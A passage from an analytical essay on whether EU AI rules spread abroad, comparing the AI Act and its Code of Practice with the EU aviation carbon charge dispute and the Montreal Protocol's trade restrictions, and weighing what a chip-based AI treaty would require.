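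| Regional uses, such as policing, education and credit scoring | Unlikely | Duties not yet in force |

The draft contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. Siegmann and Anderljung treated these as a possible later addition, and the final Act included them. Their forecast was most confident about the rules for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed most of those duties until December 2027 or later, so nobody can yet say whether that part was right.

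They were right to doubt that Washington would copy the Act. They also expected little change among Chinese technology companies, because most sold mainly at home and the others already had separate products for foreign markets, as ByteDance does with TikTok. This matters for the race argument, which is mostly about China.

Crum is more sceptical that EU rules will spread for AI as a whole. Privacy and defamation had long legal histories before the internet, whereas governments are still unsure which AI risks matter most and how to control them. He also doubts that a few large companies will dominate AI as they dominate internet platforms. Siegmann and Anderljung thought such concentration would help EU rules spread, because a few companies can adopt the same standard together without any of them being at a disadvantage.

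AI differs from earlier technology in a way that could help the EU. Crum argues that AI companies cannot create enough trust in their products by themselves, so regulation has some value to them. If a hospital in Brazil prefers a model that meets European rules, *C* may be higher than *N*, in which case the company will sell the compliant version there even if a second version costs nothing. This depends on customers caring whether a product meets those rules, which is more likely for a diagnostic tool than for a chatbot that drafts emails.

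### Who signed the Code of Practice

The best evidence about model developers is the list of companies that signed the voluntary Code of Practice. Euronews (2025) counted 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. An early European Commission list had 28 names, but by September 2026 the list in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21. Eight companies were no longer listed and one had been added, but none of the eight developed leading models.

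Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign at all, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories.

xAI's choice is interesting because it accepted the chapter with the most demanding technical work and rejected the two about documents and copyright. A restriction on training data affects what goes into the model, and a developer can't easily undo it for customers outside Europe. Testing for dangerous capabilities leaves the training data alone. This would explain xAI's preference, although it may simply have objected to the copyright rules on principle.

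A developer that signs is promising to comply with EU law, which does not oblige it to use the same filters in Brazil. But the promises on testing and protection against theft concern the model itself, so keeping them would affect customers everywhere. The European Commission accepted that signatories might need time to carry out the measures.

Even then, the EU may not have caused the change. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the Act became law, and the Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices. To some extent the EU wrote down what leading American developers had already said they would do. The Code may still stop them from abandoning those practices when competition gets tougher, and it may lead companies that had done less to adopt them. Measuring these effects would require comparing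 the companies' testing before and after August 2025, including for models they never offered in Europe.

### What the company disclosures measure

Those who think the Brussels effect has revived rely on data from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that the foundation examined 2,973 companies and that 47% of those citing the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU.

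The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies, or about 386, had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of these, or about 205, cited the Act. About 96 of those 205 companies (47%) were from outside the EU, which is roughly 3% of the whole sample. About 34 of the 96 (35%) were American.

Estimating how common the practice is outside Europe from the 47% also requires the number of non-EU companies in the sample. If, for example, 80% of the companies were from outside the EU, about 4% of non-EU companies would have cited the Act, compared with about 18% of EU companies. The practice could therefore be much less common outside Europe despite the 47% figure.

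Hajdari writes that these foreign companies are not legally obliged to follow the Act, but she also explains that the Act covers foreign companies whose systems Europeans use. A Swiss bank with German customers may cite the Act because it has to comply. Nearly 40% of the foreign companies are in information technology, and many of those probably sell in Europe. Where a company is based is therefore weak evidence of whether it follows the rules by choice.

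The data also come from what companies publish. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a report on the same project, found that companies describe policies and committees more often than working controls. About 40% reported oversight of AI by the board or a committee, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Most companies in such a broad sample use AI rather than develop models, so their disclosures might show that a telecoms company, for example, knows about the Act, but can't show that an AI laboratory has changed how it trains models.

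The GDPR finding is stronger evidence because it concerns what companies offered people outside Europe. An equivalent for AI would be a survey of whether developers apply the same filters, tests and release conditions in São Paulo as in Paris.

### What other countries copied

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has much in common with the EU Act. It sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, and it requires companies to label AI-generated content. Developers of models above a computing threshold have safety duties. The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and it requires larger foreign companies to appoint a local representative.

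The Korean legislature left out the EU's list of banned practices. The computing threshold, set by decree, is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, so fewer models reach it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), while the EU's maximum for a developer of general-purpose models is at least €15 million. The Korean government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. A large foreign developer could easily afford the Korean maximum, though it might still comply to stay on good terms with the government.

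Similar laws don't prove that one country copied another, because governments may simply be responding to the same problem, as Siegmann and Anderljung point out. Even if Korea borrowed every feature its law shares with the European one, it chose which to take, keeping the categories and dropping most of the punishment. This fits "experimentalist governance", Crum's alternative to the Brussels effect, in which governments watch each other's attempts, copy what suits them and keep their own priorities.

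China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is an older case of selective copying. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, it gives people GDPR-like protections against private companies but none against the state. They expected China to treat AI law the same way. Rules copied this way can raise Chinese companies' costs without restraining the government projects that most worry American officials.

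Elsewhere, the evidence of EU influence consists mostly of bills. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Canada and Brazil as the major economies closest to the EU's approach, and Privacy Laws & Business cites Chile as an example of imitation. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Laws modeled on the EU's may also have little effect. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, but the directive led to little significant litigation even in Europe.

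### Is the effect over or revived?

CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that few countries are copying the AI Act. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok (2025) attributes this to governments wanting their own language models and data centres, and to the United States and China competing through subsidies and export controls. Mok argues that these conditions make governments less willing to follow Brussels on AI than they were on online shopping. Lancieri and colleagues also expect other countries to resist, because they have too much at stake to let a foreign power set the rules.

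The opposing claim, in The Brussels Times and Hajdari's article, is mainly about companies. Both claims could be true, because a company can adopt a European practice in a country whose government rejects the European law. CEPA itself acknowledges that a few large developers might find it cheaper to build once to EU standards, in which case their business customers would inherit those standards.

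Some opponents of EU regulation also say it still has influence abroad. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) describes the AI Act as increasingly a global reference point and complains that European digital rules impose heavy costs on poorer countries. As an opponent of these rules, the Center has a reason to stress their influence, and so do the Act's supporters.

Current evidence doesn't establish either that the effect is over or that it has revived. Other governments have copied EU rules less than European politicians hoped. The Code probably has some influence on developers' testing and security worldwide, because those are hard to confine to Europe, but the disclosures don't establish this. The rules most likely to change other products have not yet taken effect.

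### What worldwide compliance would prove

If every developer that sells in Europe followed the Act's duties in all its markets, the cost version of the handicap objection would be weaker. A French developer competing with an American one in Brazil would no longer face a rival that had saved money by skipping the tests. People outside Europe would also be using better-tested models, which would reduce the danger that remains when one jurisdiction acts alone.

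It would not constrain developers that stay out of Europe. An American company that applied European rules in Brazil would bear a cost there that a Chinese competitor might not. The company would apply them there only because a separate version would cost more, which limits the damage. In the earlier example, selling one version in all markets leaves the company €25 million worse off outside Europe than if it could ignore the rules there for free. Siegmann and Anderljung note that companies in this position have a reason to lobby other governments for similar rules, so that local competitors bear the cost too. But they found only one EU rule, an environmental management scheme, that had demonstrably spread this way.

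The spread of testing and documentation also would not show that a country could slow development alone. Suppose a stricter rule delayed each model so much that the compliant version earned only €700 million outside Europe instead of €980 million. A company would either train a second model for €100 million and still earn €900 million there, or release the first one abroad without waiting for Europe. In both cases, the delay would apply only to Europeans.

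## The EU aviation carbon charge and foreign retaliation

Foreign governments can retaliate against a market-access rule even if it treats all companies alike. In January 2012 the EU extended its carbon charge to flights between Europe and the rest of the world. The EU suspended the extension that November, after protests from China, the United States and about two dozen other countries.

### A charge on the whole flight

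The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) caps the total emissions of the industries it covers. Companies must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and those that run short must buy more. A 2008 directive extended the system, from 2012, to airlines of every nationality for all flights landing at or leaving a European airport. An American airline and Lufthansa would both need allowances for an entire flight from Chicago to Frankfurt, including the part over Canada and the Atlantic.

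American and Canadian airlines challenged the directive in Britain, where the High Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it was valid. The Court upheld it on 21 December 2011 in the Air Transport Association of America case. It explained in a press release, *La directive intégrant des activités aériennes dans le système communautaire d'échange* (2011), that the system applied only to airlines that chose to use European airports, not to planes that merely crossed European airspace. The Court said the EU could set conditions for doing business on its territory, even if part of the pollution arose elsewhere.

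The Court also rejected the claim that the system was a fuel tax, which the "open skies" agreement between the EU and the United States would have prohibited. A fuel tax rises directly with the fuel an airline uses, whereas the cost of the ETS also depended on the market price of allowances and how many the airline received free. An airline with allowances to spare could even make a profit.

This reasoning would help the EU defend the AI Act's testing duties, since developers do much of the testing in California but become subject to the duties only by entering the EU market. In aviation, though, winning in court did not settle the dispute.

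### Chinese and American retaliation

The first reports of Chinese retaliation came before the charge began. In June 2011, CAPA's *Hong Kong Airlines' A380 order in doubt due to EU ETS dispute* (2011) cited press reports that China had blocked Hong Kong Airlines' order for the A380, Airbus's largest plane. In January 2012 the airline said its order for ten A380s, worth about $3.8 billion at list prices, would go ahead, according to RNZ's *A380 planes ordered by HKA* (2012). By March it was threatening to cancel. Its president told the South China Morning Post, "We cannot do something which is against our country's interest", according to DW's *Carbon trade war heats up* (2012).

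On 6 February, China forbade its airlines to take part in the ETS without government approval. A month later, Louis Gallois, the head of Airbus's parent company, said Beijing was refusing to approve orders for long-haul jets (AFP's *EADS says EU carbon tax blocking Airbus orders from China* (2012)). Australian Aviation (2012) put the orders at $12 billion, for ten A380s and 35 smaller A330s. Airbus wanted the EU to reconsider the charge, so it had a reason to stress the damage, and the delayed orders weren't necessarily lost. Still, the airline's own statement supports the claim of government pressure.

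On 12 November 2012, the EU announced that it was suspending the charge, before the American law was enacted. According to the legislative history in U.S. Congress' *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012), the Senate passed the bill on 21 September, the House passed it on 13 November, and it became law on 27 November. The law is often described as a cause of the EU's retreat, but any influence must have come from the threat of its passage, which may well have played a part.

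The law required the transport secretary to forbid American airlines to comply with the ETS, but only if he found a ban to be in the public interest after weighing the effects on consumers, airlines, the environment and foreign relations. It also required officials to use their existing powers to protect the airlines from the cost of the ETS, but they could not use public money to pay the airlines' penalties.

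The EU's official reason for suspending the charge was progress at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, whose governing council had set up a group on 9 November to work on a global scheme. In a note to ministers (Council of the EU, *EU/ETS Aviation*, 2012), the European Commission called the suspension a show of goodwill. *EU ETS update* (2013), a briefing by the law firm HFW, adds that pressure had intensified as April 2013 approached, when airlines were due to hand in their first allowances. The two explanations are compatible, since the ICAO talks gave the EU a respectable way to avoid a confrontation that was only months away.

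The suspension, known as "stop the clock", covered all airlines on flights to and from non-European countries. Flights within Europe stayed in the ETS. Lufthansa was therefore at no disadvantage to an American airline on the Chicago route, because neither had to pay. The EU kept treating airlines equally but stopped charging for most of the emissions it had set out to reduce.

### Did the charge produce CORSIA?

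In 2016 ICAO agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Connie Hedegaard, the EU's climate commissioner in 2012, had said other countries were prepared to act in ICAO because they disliked the European scheme, according to NBAA (2012), an American business aviation association. In *Disappointing, short-sighted Senate bill could jeopardize international action on aviation pollution*, the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, called the EU law the only measure that had moved ICAO.

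Both had supported the charge and wanted it to have achieved something, but the timing supports their view. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had required its richer members to pursue limits on aviation emissions through ICAO, yet a global scheme became a serious prospect only once the EU had started to act alone. The EU also made its suspension of the charge conditional on ICAO finding a solution, so the charge could return if ICAO failed. The EU probably sped up CORSIA, although nobody can know what ICAO would have agreed without the charge.

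CORSIA is much weaker than the ETS. Airlines can buy credits from climate projects elsewhere instead of reducing their own emissions, and they need credits only for emissions above a baseline, which is now 85% of the 2019 level. *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026) puts the price of a credit at $10–22 per tonne, compared with €66–93 for an ETS allowance.

The gap in cost is wider than the gap in price because CORSIA makes airlines offset only their emissions above a baseline. Suppose the flights it covers emitted 100 million tonnes in 2019 and emit 110 million now. With a baseline of 85 million, airlines must offset 25 million tonnes. At $15 a credit, this costs them $375 million, or about $3.40 for each tonne they emit. Under the ETS, with no free allowances and a price of €80 a tonne, they would pay more than 20 times as much per tonne.

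CORSIA's coverage is also weak, because it is voluntary until 2027 and leaves out flights to and from countries that have not joined, including China, India, Brazil and Russia. Brazzola estimates that it covers about 60% of international aviation emissions. That share should increase when membership becomes mandatory for most states, but the problems with the baseline and cheap credits would remain. Brazzola thinks today's compromise is close to the most ICAO can agree on.

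### The 2026 review

EU law required the Commission to judge by 1 July 2026 whether CORSIA was strong enough. One test was whether the participating countries accounted for more than 70% of international aviation emissions. If CORSIA failed the assessment, the Commission had to propose extending the ETS to departing flights "as appropriate", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. The law was therefore a conditional commitment with a deadline and a measurable trigger, but it let the Commission decide how far the extension should go.

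CORSIA failed, and the Commission published its proposal on 17 July. From 2029, the ETS would cover departing flights to airports within 5,000 km of Frankfurt, which includes Istanbul and Dubai but excludes the United States, China, India and Brazil. Arriving flights would stay exempt, and airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA. The extension would bring about 21 million more tonnes of emissions a year under the ETS, according to an estimate by the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) reported by GreenAir News. Brazzola puts the figure for all departing flights at about 80 million, so the proposal would cover roughly a quarter of what the EU now leaves out.

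De Briant (2026) writes in *EU expands aviation carbon market as doubts grow over global emissions rules* that the Commission limited the scheme's geographic reach to avoid a backlash from the United States and China. The campaign group Opportunity Green said that the Commission had "given in to bullies" and pointed out that the proposal includes North Africa despite its relatively low traffic.

The EU also has a commercial reason to start with nearby airports. If it charged for all departing flights, a passenger could avoid part of the charge on a direct flight from Paris to Singapore by changing planes in Dubai, since only the first leg would be covered. This form of leakage disappears under the proposal, which charges for the leg to Dubai but not for the direct flight. But this explains only why the EU would include Dubai. Leakage is a poor reason to exempt New York, because few people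 would fly there from Paris via Istanbul to save on allowances.

The exemption has not satisfied the countries it was meant to placate. The US Department of Transportation said it was "deeply concerned" and might take steps to protect American consumers and businesses, although the proposal does not cover any flights to the United States. *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency* (Lampert, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, supported by Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, argued at an ICAO meeting in November that CORSIA should be the only scheme for international flights. So far these countries have only objected, and none has repeated China's 2012 ban.

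The European Parliament and member states must still approve the proposal. According to *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026), Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, wanted a deal by the end of 2026, but an earlier document set a target of the first quarter of 2027. The current exemption expires on 31 December 2026. Destination 2050, an alliance of European aviation associations, warned that the full charge would return automatically if the exemption lapsed during the negotiations.

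Even if the proposal passes, the threat to other countries is modest. The European Commission plans another assessment in 2032. Its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) states that the Commission would shrink the ETS again if CORSIA succeeds, and "may consider" covering all departing flights if CORSIA fails. Countries the proposal does not cover have little reason to strengthen CORSIA if its failure has no certain consequence for them.

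### American pressure on EU digital law

The United States has threatened trade measures against EU digital law as well. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the US Trade Representative to scrutinise European taxes on digital services and two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The first restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, and the second governs online content. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Trade Representative impose tariffs or other restrictions in response to foreign practices found to be discriminatory. According to Mondaq, Section 301 investigations into the digital taxes were still under way in spring 2026.

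The administration has also linked the rules to steel. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, hinted that cuts to the 50% American tariffs on steel and aluminium would depend on the EU relaxing its digital rules. The EU regards this as a breach of the trade truce the two sides reached at Turnberry in Scotland in July 2025. The link is clever because Washington doesn't have to impose new tariffs, and European steelmakers who want relief have a reason to lobby against digital rules that don't affect them.

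The United States has also used personal sanctions, imposing them on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner and an architect of the two laws. The EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it answer economic pressure with trade restrictions. Mondaq suggests that the EU could withhold the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for producing advanced chips. The EU has never used the instrument, and withholding the machines would also hurt ASML.

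American officials have complained mostly about the platform laws, so these disputes are only indirect evidence about the AI Act. A better test is whether the EU has weakened the Act itself.

### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

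The stated reason is that technical standards were late. The Act sets broad requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, and standards tell companies how to meet them. Without standards, a maker of recruitment software would have to guess what a regulator would accept. Other preparations were late too. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still asking for comments on the form that some users of high-risk systems must complete to assess the effect on people's rights.

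Critics claim that pressure from Washington and technology companies was the real cause of the delay. The timing is consistent with this, since the EU was trying to protect the Turnberry truce while it negotiated it. The aviation case shows that an official reason can be true without being the only one, because ICAO had made progress in November 2012 and Airbus was also worried about its orders.

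But the Omnibus would be an odd concession to Washington, because it left the timetable unchanged for the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American developers. It also added the ban on non-consensual sexual images, and its delay helps a German maker of medical devices as much as an American one. Late standards are enough to explain some delay, though outside pressure may have made the EU more willing to accept a long one. The public evidence doesn't show how much either contributed.

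### When retaliation costs more than the rule is worth

In the two-country game, a country that regulated alone with a market-access rule got a payoff of 1.5, compared with 1 if it held off. If retaliation lowers that payoff by more than 0.5, the country does better by holding off.

Retaliation is also uncertain, so a regulator has to weigh its likelihood. Suppose that applying a rule to foreign companies is worth €2 billion a year to the EU, and that retaliation would cost it €10 billion. The EU should drop the rule if it puts the chance of retaliation above 20%. A narrower rule worth only €500 million would be a better choice if it cut that chance to 2%, because the expected loss would then be €200 million. The 5,000 km circle similarly narrows the charge to reduce the risk of retaliation.

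The cost of complying with a rule is a poor guide to how strongly other governments will react, because a government that fears a precedent may spend far more fighting the rule than its companies would spend complying with it. According to Brazzola's figures, the ETS now adds only about €7 to the average flight within Europe. In 2012, China objected that the EU was violating its sovereignty by pricing emissions outside EU territory.

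China's threat to retaliate against Airbus was more credible because Beijing could carry it out with little harm to itself. Chinese airlines needed official approval to buy planes and could buy many of them from Boeing instead. The damage was also concentrated on one company with influence in several European capitals, while the benefit of lower emissions was spread over the whole world.

A government can also forbid its companies to comply, as China did. The EU then has to choose between tolerating the defiance and shutting the companies out. European airlines could have replaced at least some of the Chinese flights. American AI models would be harder to replace because they account for nearly all European chatbot traffic. If Washington ordered developers not to cooperate, the Commission's threat to take a model off the market would therefore be less credible. The developers would have reason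 to oppose such an order, because they would lose European customers. So far, every company has answered the Commission's first requests for information.

Beijing has less reason to fight the AI Act than it had to fight the aviation charge, since Chinese developers earn little in Europe.

### The push for global rules after the midterms

The EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections. Voter surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centres contributed to the result, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the EU was raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

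A friendlier Congress could pass domestic AI rules or limit the president's power over tariffs, but he could veto either. He also controls American diplomacy and still opposes global regulation. The elections therefore improve the EU's chances mainly after he leaves office in January 2029.

In 2012 the EU could offer to suspend its aviation carbon charge in return for talks. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to accept American safety tests in place of European ones, much as the aviation proposal lets airlines deduct their CORSIA costs. The United States would need its own testing requirement for this to work.

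## The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions on non-parties

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. Members agreed to cut their own production and consumption of the chemicals and to restrict trade in them with non-members. A country that disliked these trade restrictions had to take on all the members together, whereas China could put pressure on the EU over its aviation charge because the EU was acting alone.

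### What Article 4 prohibits

The restrictions came in stages. The original text, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-parties by 1 January 1990, within a year of the treaty's entry into force.

The 1987 text banned only developing members from exporting to non-parties, starting on 1 January 1993. For richer members it changed the accounting instead, as the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains. A country's consumption meant its production plus its imports minus its exports, and from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If a country made 100 tonnes of CFCs each year, imported none and exported 30, including 10 to a non-party, its consumption would be 70 tonnes in 1992 and 80 in 1993, even though domestic use had not changed. Because the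 treaty capped consumption, each tonne sold to a non-party used up part of the seller's own allowance. The amended text published by UNEP bans every member from such exports from the same date.

A refrigerator maker could easily have avoided a ban on the chemicals alone by moving to a non-party, filling its machines with CFCs there and shipping them to members. Article 4 therefore required members to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals and to stop importing those products from non-parties within a year of the list taking effect. Members that objected to the list were exempt from this import ban.

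The treaty also required members to study a ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as a circuit board that a factory had cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this was "not feasible" for the time being and asked their technical panel to keep reviewing it (UNEP's *Decision V/17*). The decision gives no reasons, but one was probably that a board cleaned with CFCs looks like any other, so a customs officer would have to know how a foreign factory had cleaned it.

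A non-party could avoid the restrictions if a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and trade rules, and it had supplied the data to prove it. Anyone certifying countries' AI rules would have to make a similar judgment. A country that had joined could still face restrictions as members added chemicals to the treaty, because it counted as a non-party for any new chemical whose limits it had not accepted.

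Cutting off supplies also gives non-parties a reason to build their own factories. To prevent this, members agreed in Article 4 to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals to non-parties, and to refuse new subsidies or loans for exporting factories to them.

### Why the treaty waited for two-thirds of consumption

The treaty could take effect on 1 January 1989 only if it had been ratified by at least eleven countries or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986 (UNEP's *Article 16*). Enough of them ratified it in time.

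In the two-country game, a government that regulated first risked getting the lone regulator's payoff of 0. The threshold removed most of that risk, because a country that ratified early was not bound until most of the market was bound too. It also gave the largest consumer nearly a veto. American industry used about a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, so if the United States had stayed out, nearly every other consumer would have had to ratify for the protocol to take effect.

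The threshold mattered for the trade restrictions too. A small group that refused to trade with everyone else would mainly have hurt itself.

### Barrett's tipping argument

The economist Scott Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, attributes the Montreal Protocol's success partly to credible sanctions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says trade restrictions have two legitimate purposes, to offset leakage and to deter countries from staying out of a treaty.

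A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so leakage, the movement of production to non-parties, would have defeated an ozone treaty. Under the import bans, a factory that moved to a non-party lost its customers in member countries.

The deterrent gets stronger as more countries join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, an article about Barrett's work, describes how each new member shrank the market left to outsiders, until the remaining countries had little choice but to join.

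Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 trading partners of equal size. Complying with the treaty costs it 20 more than it gains from its own cuts, and losing trade in the restricted goods costs it 1 per partner. If 50 partners have joined, it loses trade with 50 partners whether it joins or not, so it stays out and saves the 20. If 70 have joined, it loses trade with 70 by staying out but with only 30 by joining. Joining then saves 40 in trade, more than the 20 it costs.

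The tipping point is 60 members. More generally, if *c* is the net cost of complying and *t* the loss per partner, a country gains by joining only when more than 50 + *c*/(2*t*) of the 100 partners are members. A world with no members and a world with full membership are therefore both stable. In this example, a treaty that took effect once two-thirds of the partners had joined would start just past the tipping point.

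If *c* is more than 100 times *t*, the country stays out even when all its partners have joined.

Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. Barrett doubts they would be in a climate treaty, where trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. Restricting trade in CFCs was much less painful. American companies sold just over $500 million worth of CFCs a year, a small amount for the American economy, and a member that refused foreign CFCs protected its own producers.

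### Other reasons the treaty worked

Cheap substitutes alone might explain the treaty's success, even without Article 4. CFCs made up less than 2% of the $28 billion annual value of the goods and services that involved them in the United States, so a substitute at five times the price would have added only about 7%. The bigger worry was the $128 billion of installed equipment that relied on CFCs. Industry insisted that it had no acceptable alternatives, but the OECD cites case studies in which many American industries gave up CFCs faster or more cheaply than they had predicted.

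This explanation is compatible with Barrett's. Cheap substitutes reduce *c*, and if *c* falls from 20 to 4 in the example, the tipping point falls from 60 members to 52. But as long as the substitutes cost more than CFCs, an outsider could still undercut the members by continuing to use CFCs, and Article 4 took away much of the profit in doing so.

DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, had its own reasons to accept controls. In October 1986 it announced that alternatives could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. A company that can make the replacement gains when governments restrict the original, especially if its foreign competitors face the same limits. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, while the European Community wanted to limit production capacity. The negotiators agreed to control both production and consumption so that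 no region would get most of the commercial advantage. Producers' interests therefore help explain how the Americans and Europeans reached a deal, but they explain little about countries that only bought the chemicals.

Some governments also had enough to gain at home to act alone. Canada, Sweden and Norway took measures similar to the American aerosol ban years before any treaty required it. Sunstein (2007), an American legal scholar, writes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that no nation could make significant progress on ozone by itself, especially in the long run. A country may still gain from giving up CFCs in hairspray, even if that comes nowhere near saving the ozone layer. Domestic benefits explain why a few rich countries moved first, but not why nearly everyone else followed.

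Money is the most obvious rival explanation for why poorer countries joined. In June 1990, members meeting in London created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay poorer ones' compliance costs. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person also had ten extra years to meet the limits. During that time, richer members could produce up to 15% above their own limits, partly to supply these countries. A poor country that joined got money, time and a legal supply of CFCs, while one that stayed out faced an export ban from 1993. According to the International Science Council, all 142 developing countries had stopped using CFCs and several related chemicals by 2010. It also credits the trade restrictions with getting more countries to participate.

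### China and India

China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had wanted financial help before they would accept limits, and they joined only after the London meeting promised it. The import ban had been in force since January 1990 without bringing them in, which suggests that money mattered more to them than the trade restrictions did.

The dates don't settle the question, because China and India also joined before the export ban began. A ban on products containing CFCs was also coming, and it threatened any country that hoped to export refrigerators. Without evidence from inside the two governments, nobody can tell how much each consideration mattered. But both countries could make their own CFCs and had huge home markets, so exclusion from trade was less of a threat to them than to a small country that imported all its CFCs.

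Article 4 was probably most effective at preventing leakage and bringing in countries that depended on parties for supplies or sales. Bringing in large countries with their own producers seems to have also required the Multilateral Fund.

### Chips and models compared with CFCs

Members of an AI treaty modelled on Article 4 would need something to withhold from non-parties. The best candidate is the advanced chips used to train and run AI models.

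| | CFCs | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes them | A few chemical companies dominated | A handful of companies control key steps | Many developers |
| Can customs officers stop them? | Yes, apart from smuggling | Yes, apart from smuggling | No, anyone with a copy can send another |
| Where the harm comes from | Release into the air | What the owner runs on them | What the user does with them |
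| Substitute | Other chemicals, within years | None for training the largest models | Smaller or more specialised models |
| Large outsiders | Could make their own | China is building its own supply chain | China already has its own models |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that a chip treaty would have to monitor only a few companies. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors they contain. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory the chips need.

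Unlike a CFC, though, a chip is harmful only in some uses. The same chip can run a hospital's scheduling software or train a dangerous model, so members would have to inspect how people use chips rather than simply phase them out. Scher and colleagues would require a monitored facility for any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

CFCs are also easier to police after the fact, because they end up in the air. Measurements published in 2019 traced an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC to eastern China. Training a model leaves no such trace. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 H100s or more, but that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

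Model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, would be much harder to control. A developer that posts them online can't recall the copies. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the training limit they propose, and they accept that treaty members could not stop people from using those with openly released weights. A treaty could at most keep unreleased weights secure and limit further training of the released ones.

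Restrictions on AI products would face the problem that Montreal's members gave up on, which is telling how a product was made. An inspector might find a banned model inside an app, just as one might find CFCs inside a refrigerator. A drug that a company designed with the model is more like the circuit board, because nothing in the pill reveals how the company found it. The EU AI Act's clause on output is meant to cover some work done with AI abroad, but it would be very hard to enforce at a border.

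Members would also have to agree on a list of what to control. Montreal started with eight chemicals, and a laboratory can test for each of them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of security agreements and their lessons for AI, notes that Wassenaar's members have had trouble agreeing on what to control.

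Even an agreed limit would soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a model trained at their limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could match one that once took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The Montreal Protocol partly addresses this problem by letting members tighten the limits on listed chemicals through "adjustments", which bind all members after six months without a new round of ratification. Scher and colleagues go further and would let the head of their proposed technical body change limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days.

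The lack of a substitute is a more serious difficulty. People who buy refrigerators will accept a different coolant as long as it keeps food cold, but people who buy the most capable AI models want the capability itself, which may be what makes the models dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists alternative technologies among the conditions for Montreal's success, along with scientific consensus and fair sharing of the costs. It adds that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition.

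How much this matters depends on the rule. If a treaty only required safety tests, a tested model would be a good substitute for an untested one, and *c* would be fairly small. If the treaty halted the development of more capable models, each government would have to give up the military and economic advantages it expected from them. For a government that thinks the first country to develop such models will dominate the others, *c* could be so large that no loss of trade would persuade it to join.

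### Would it work on China?

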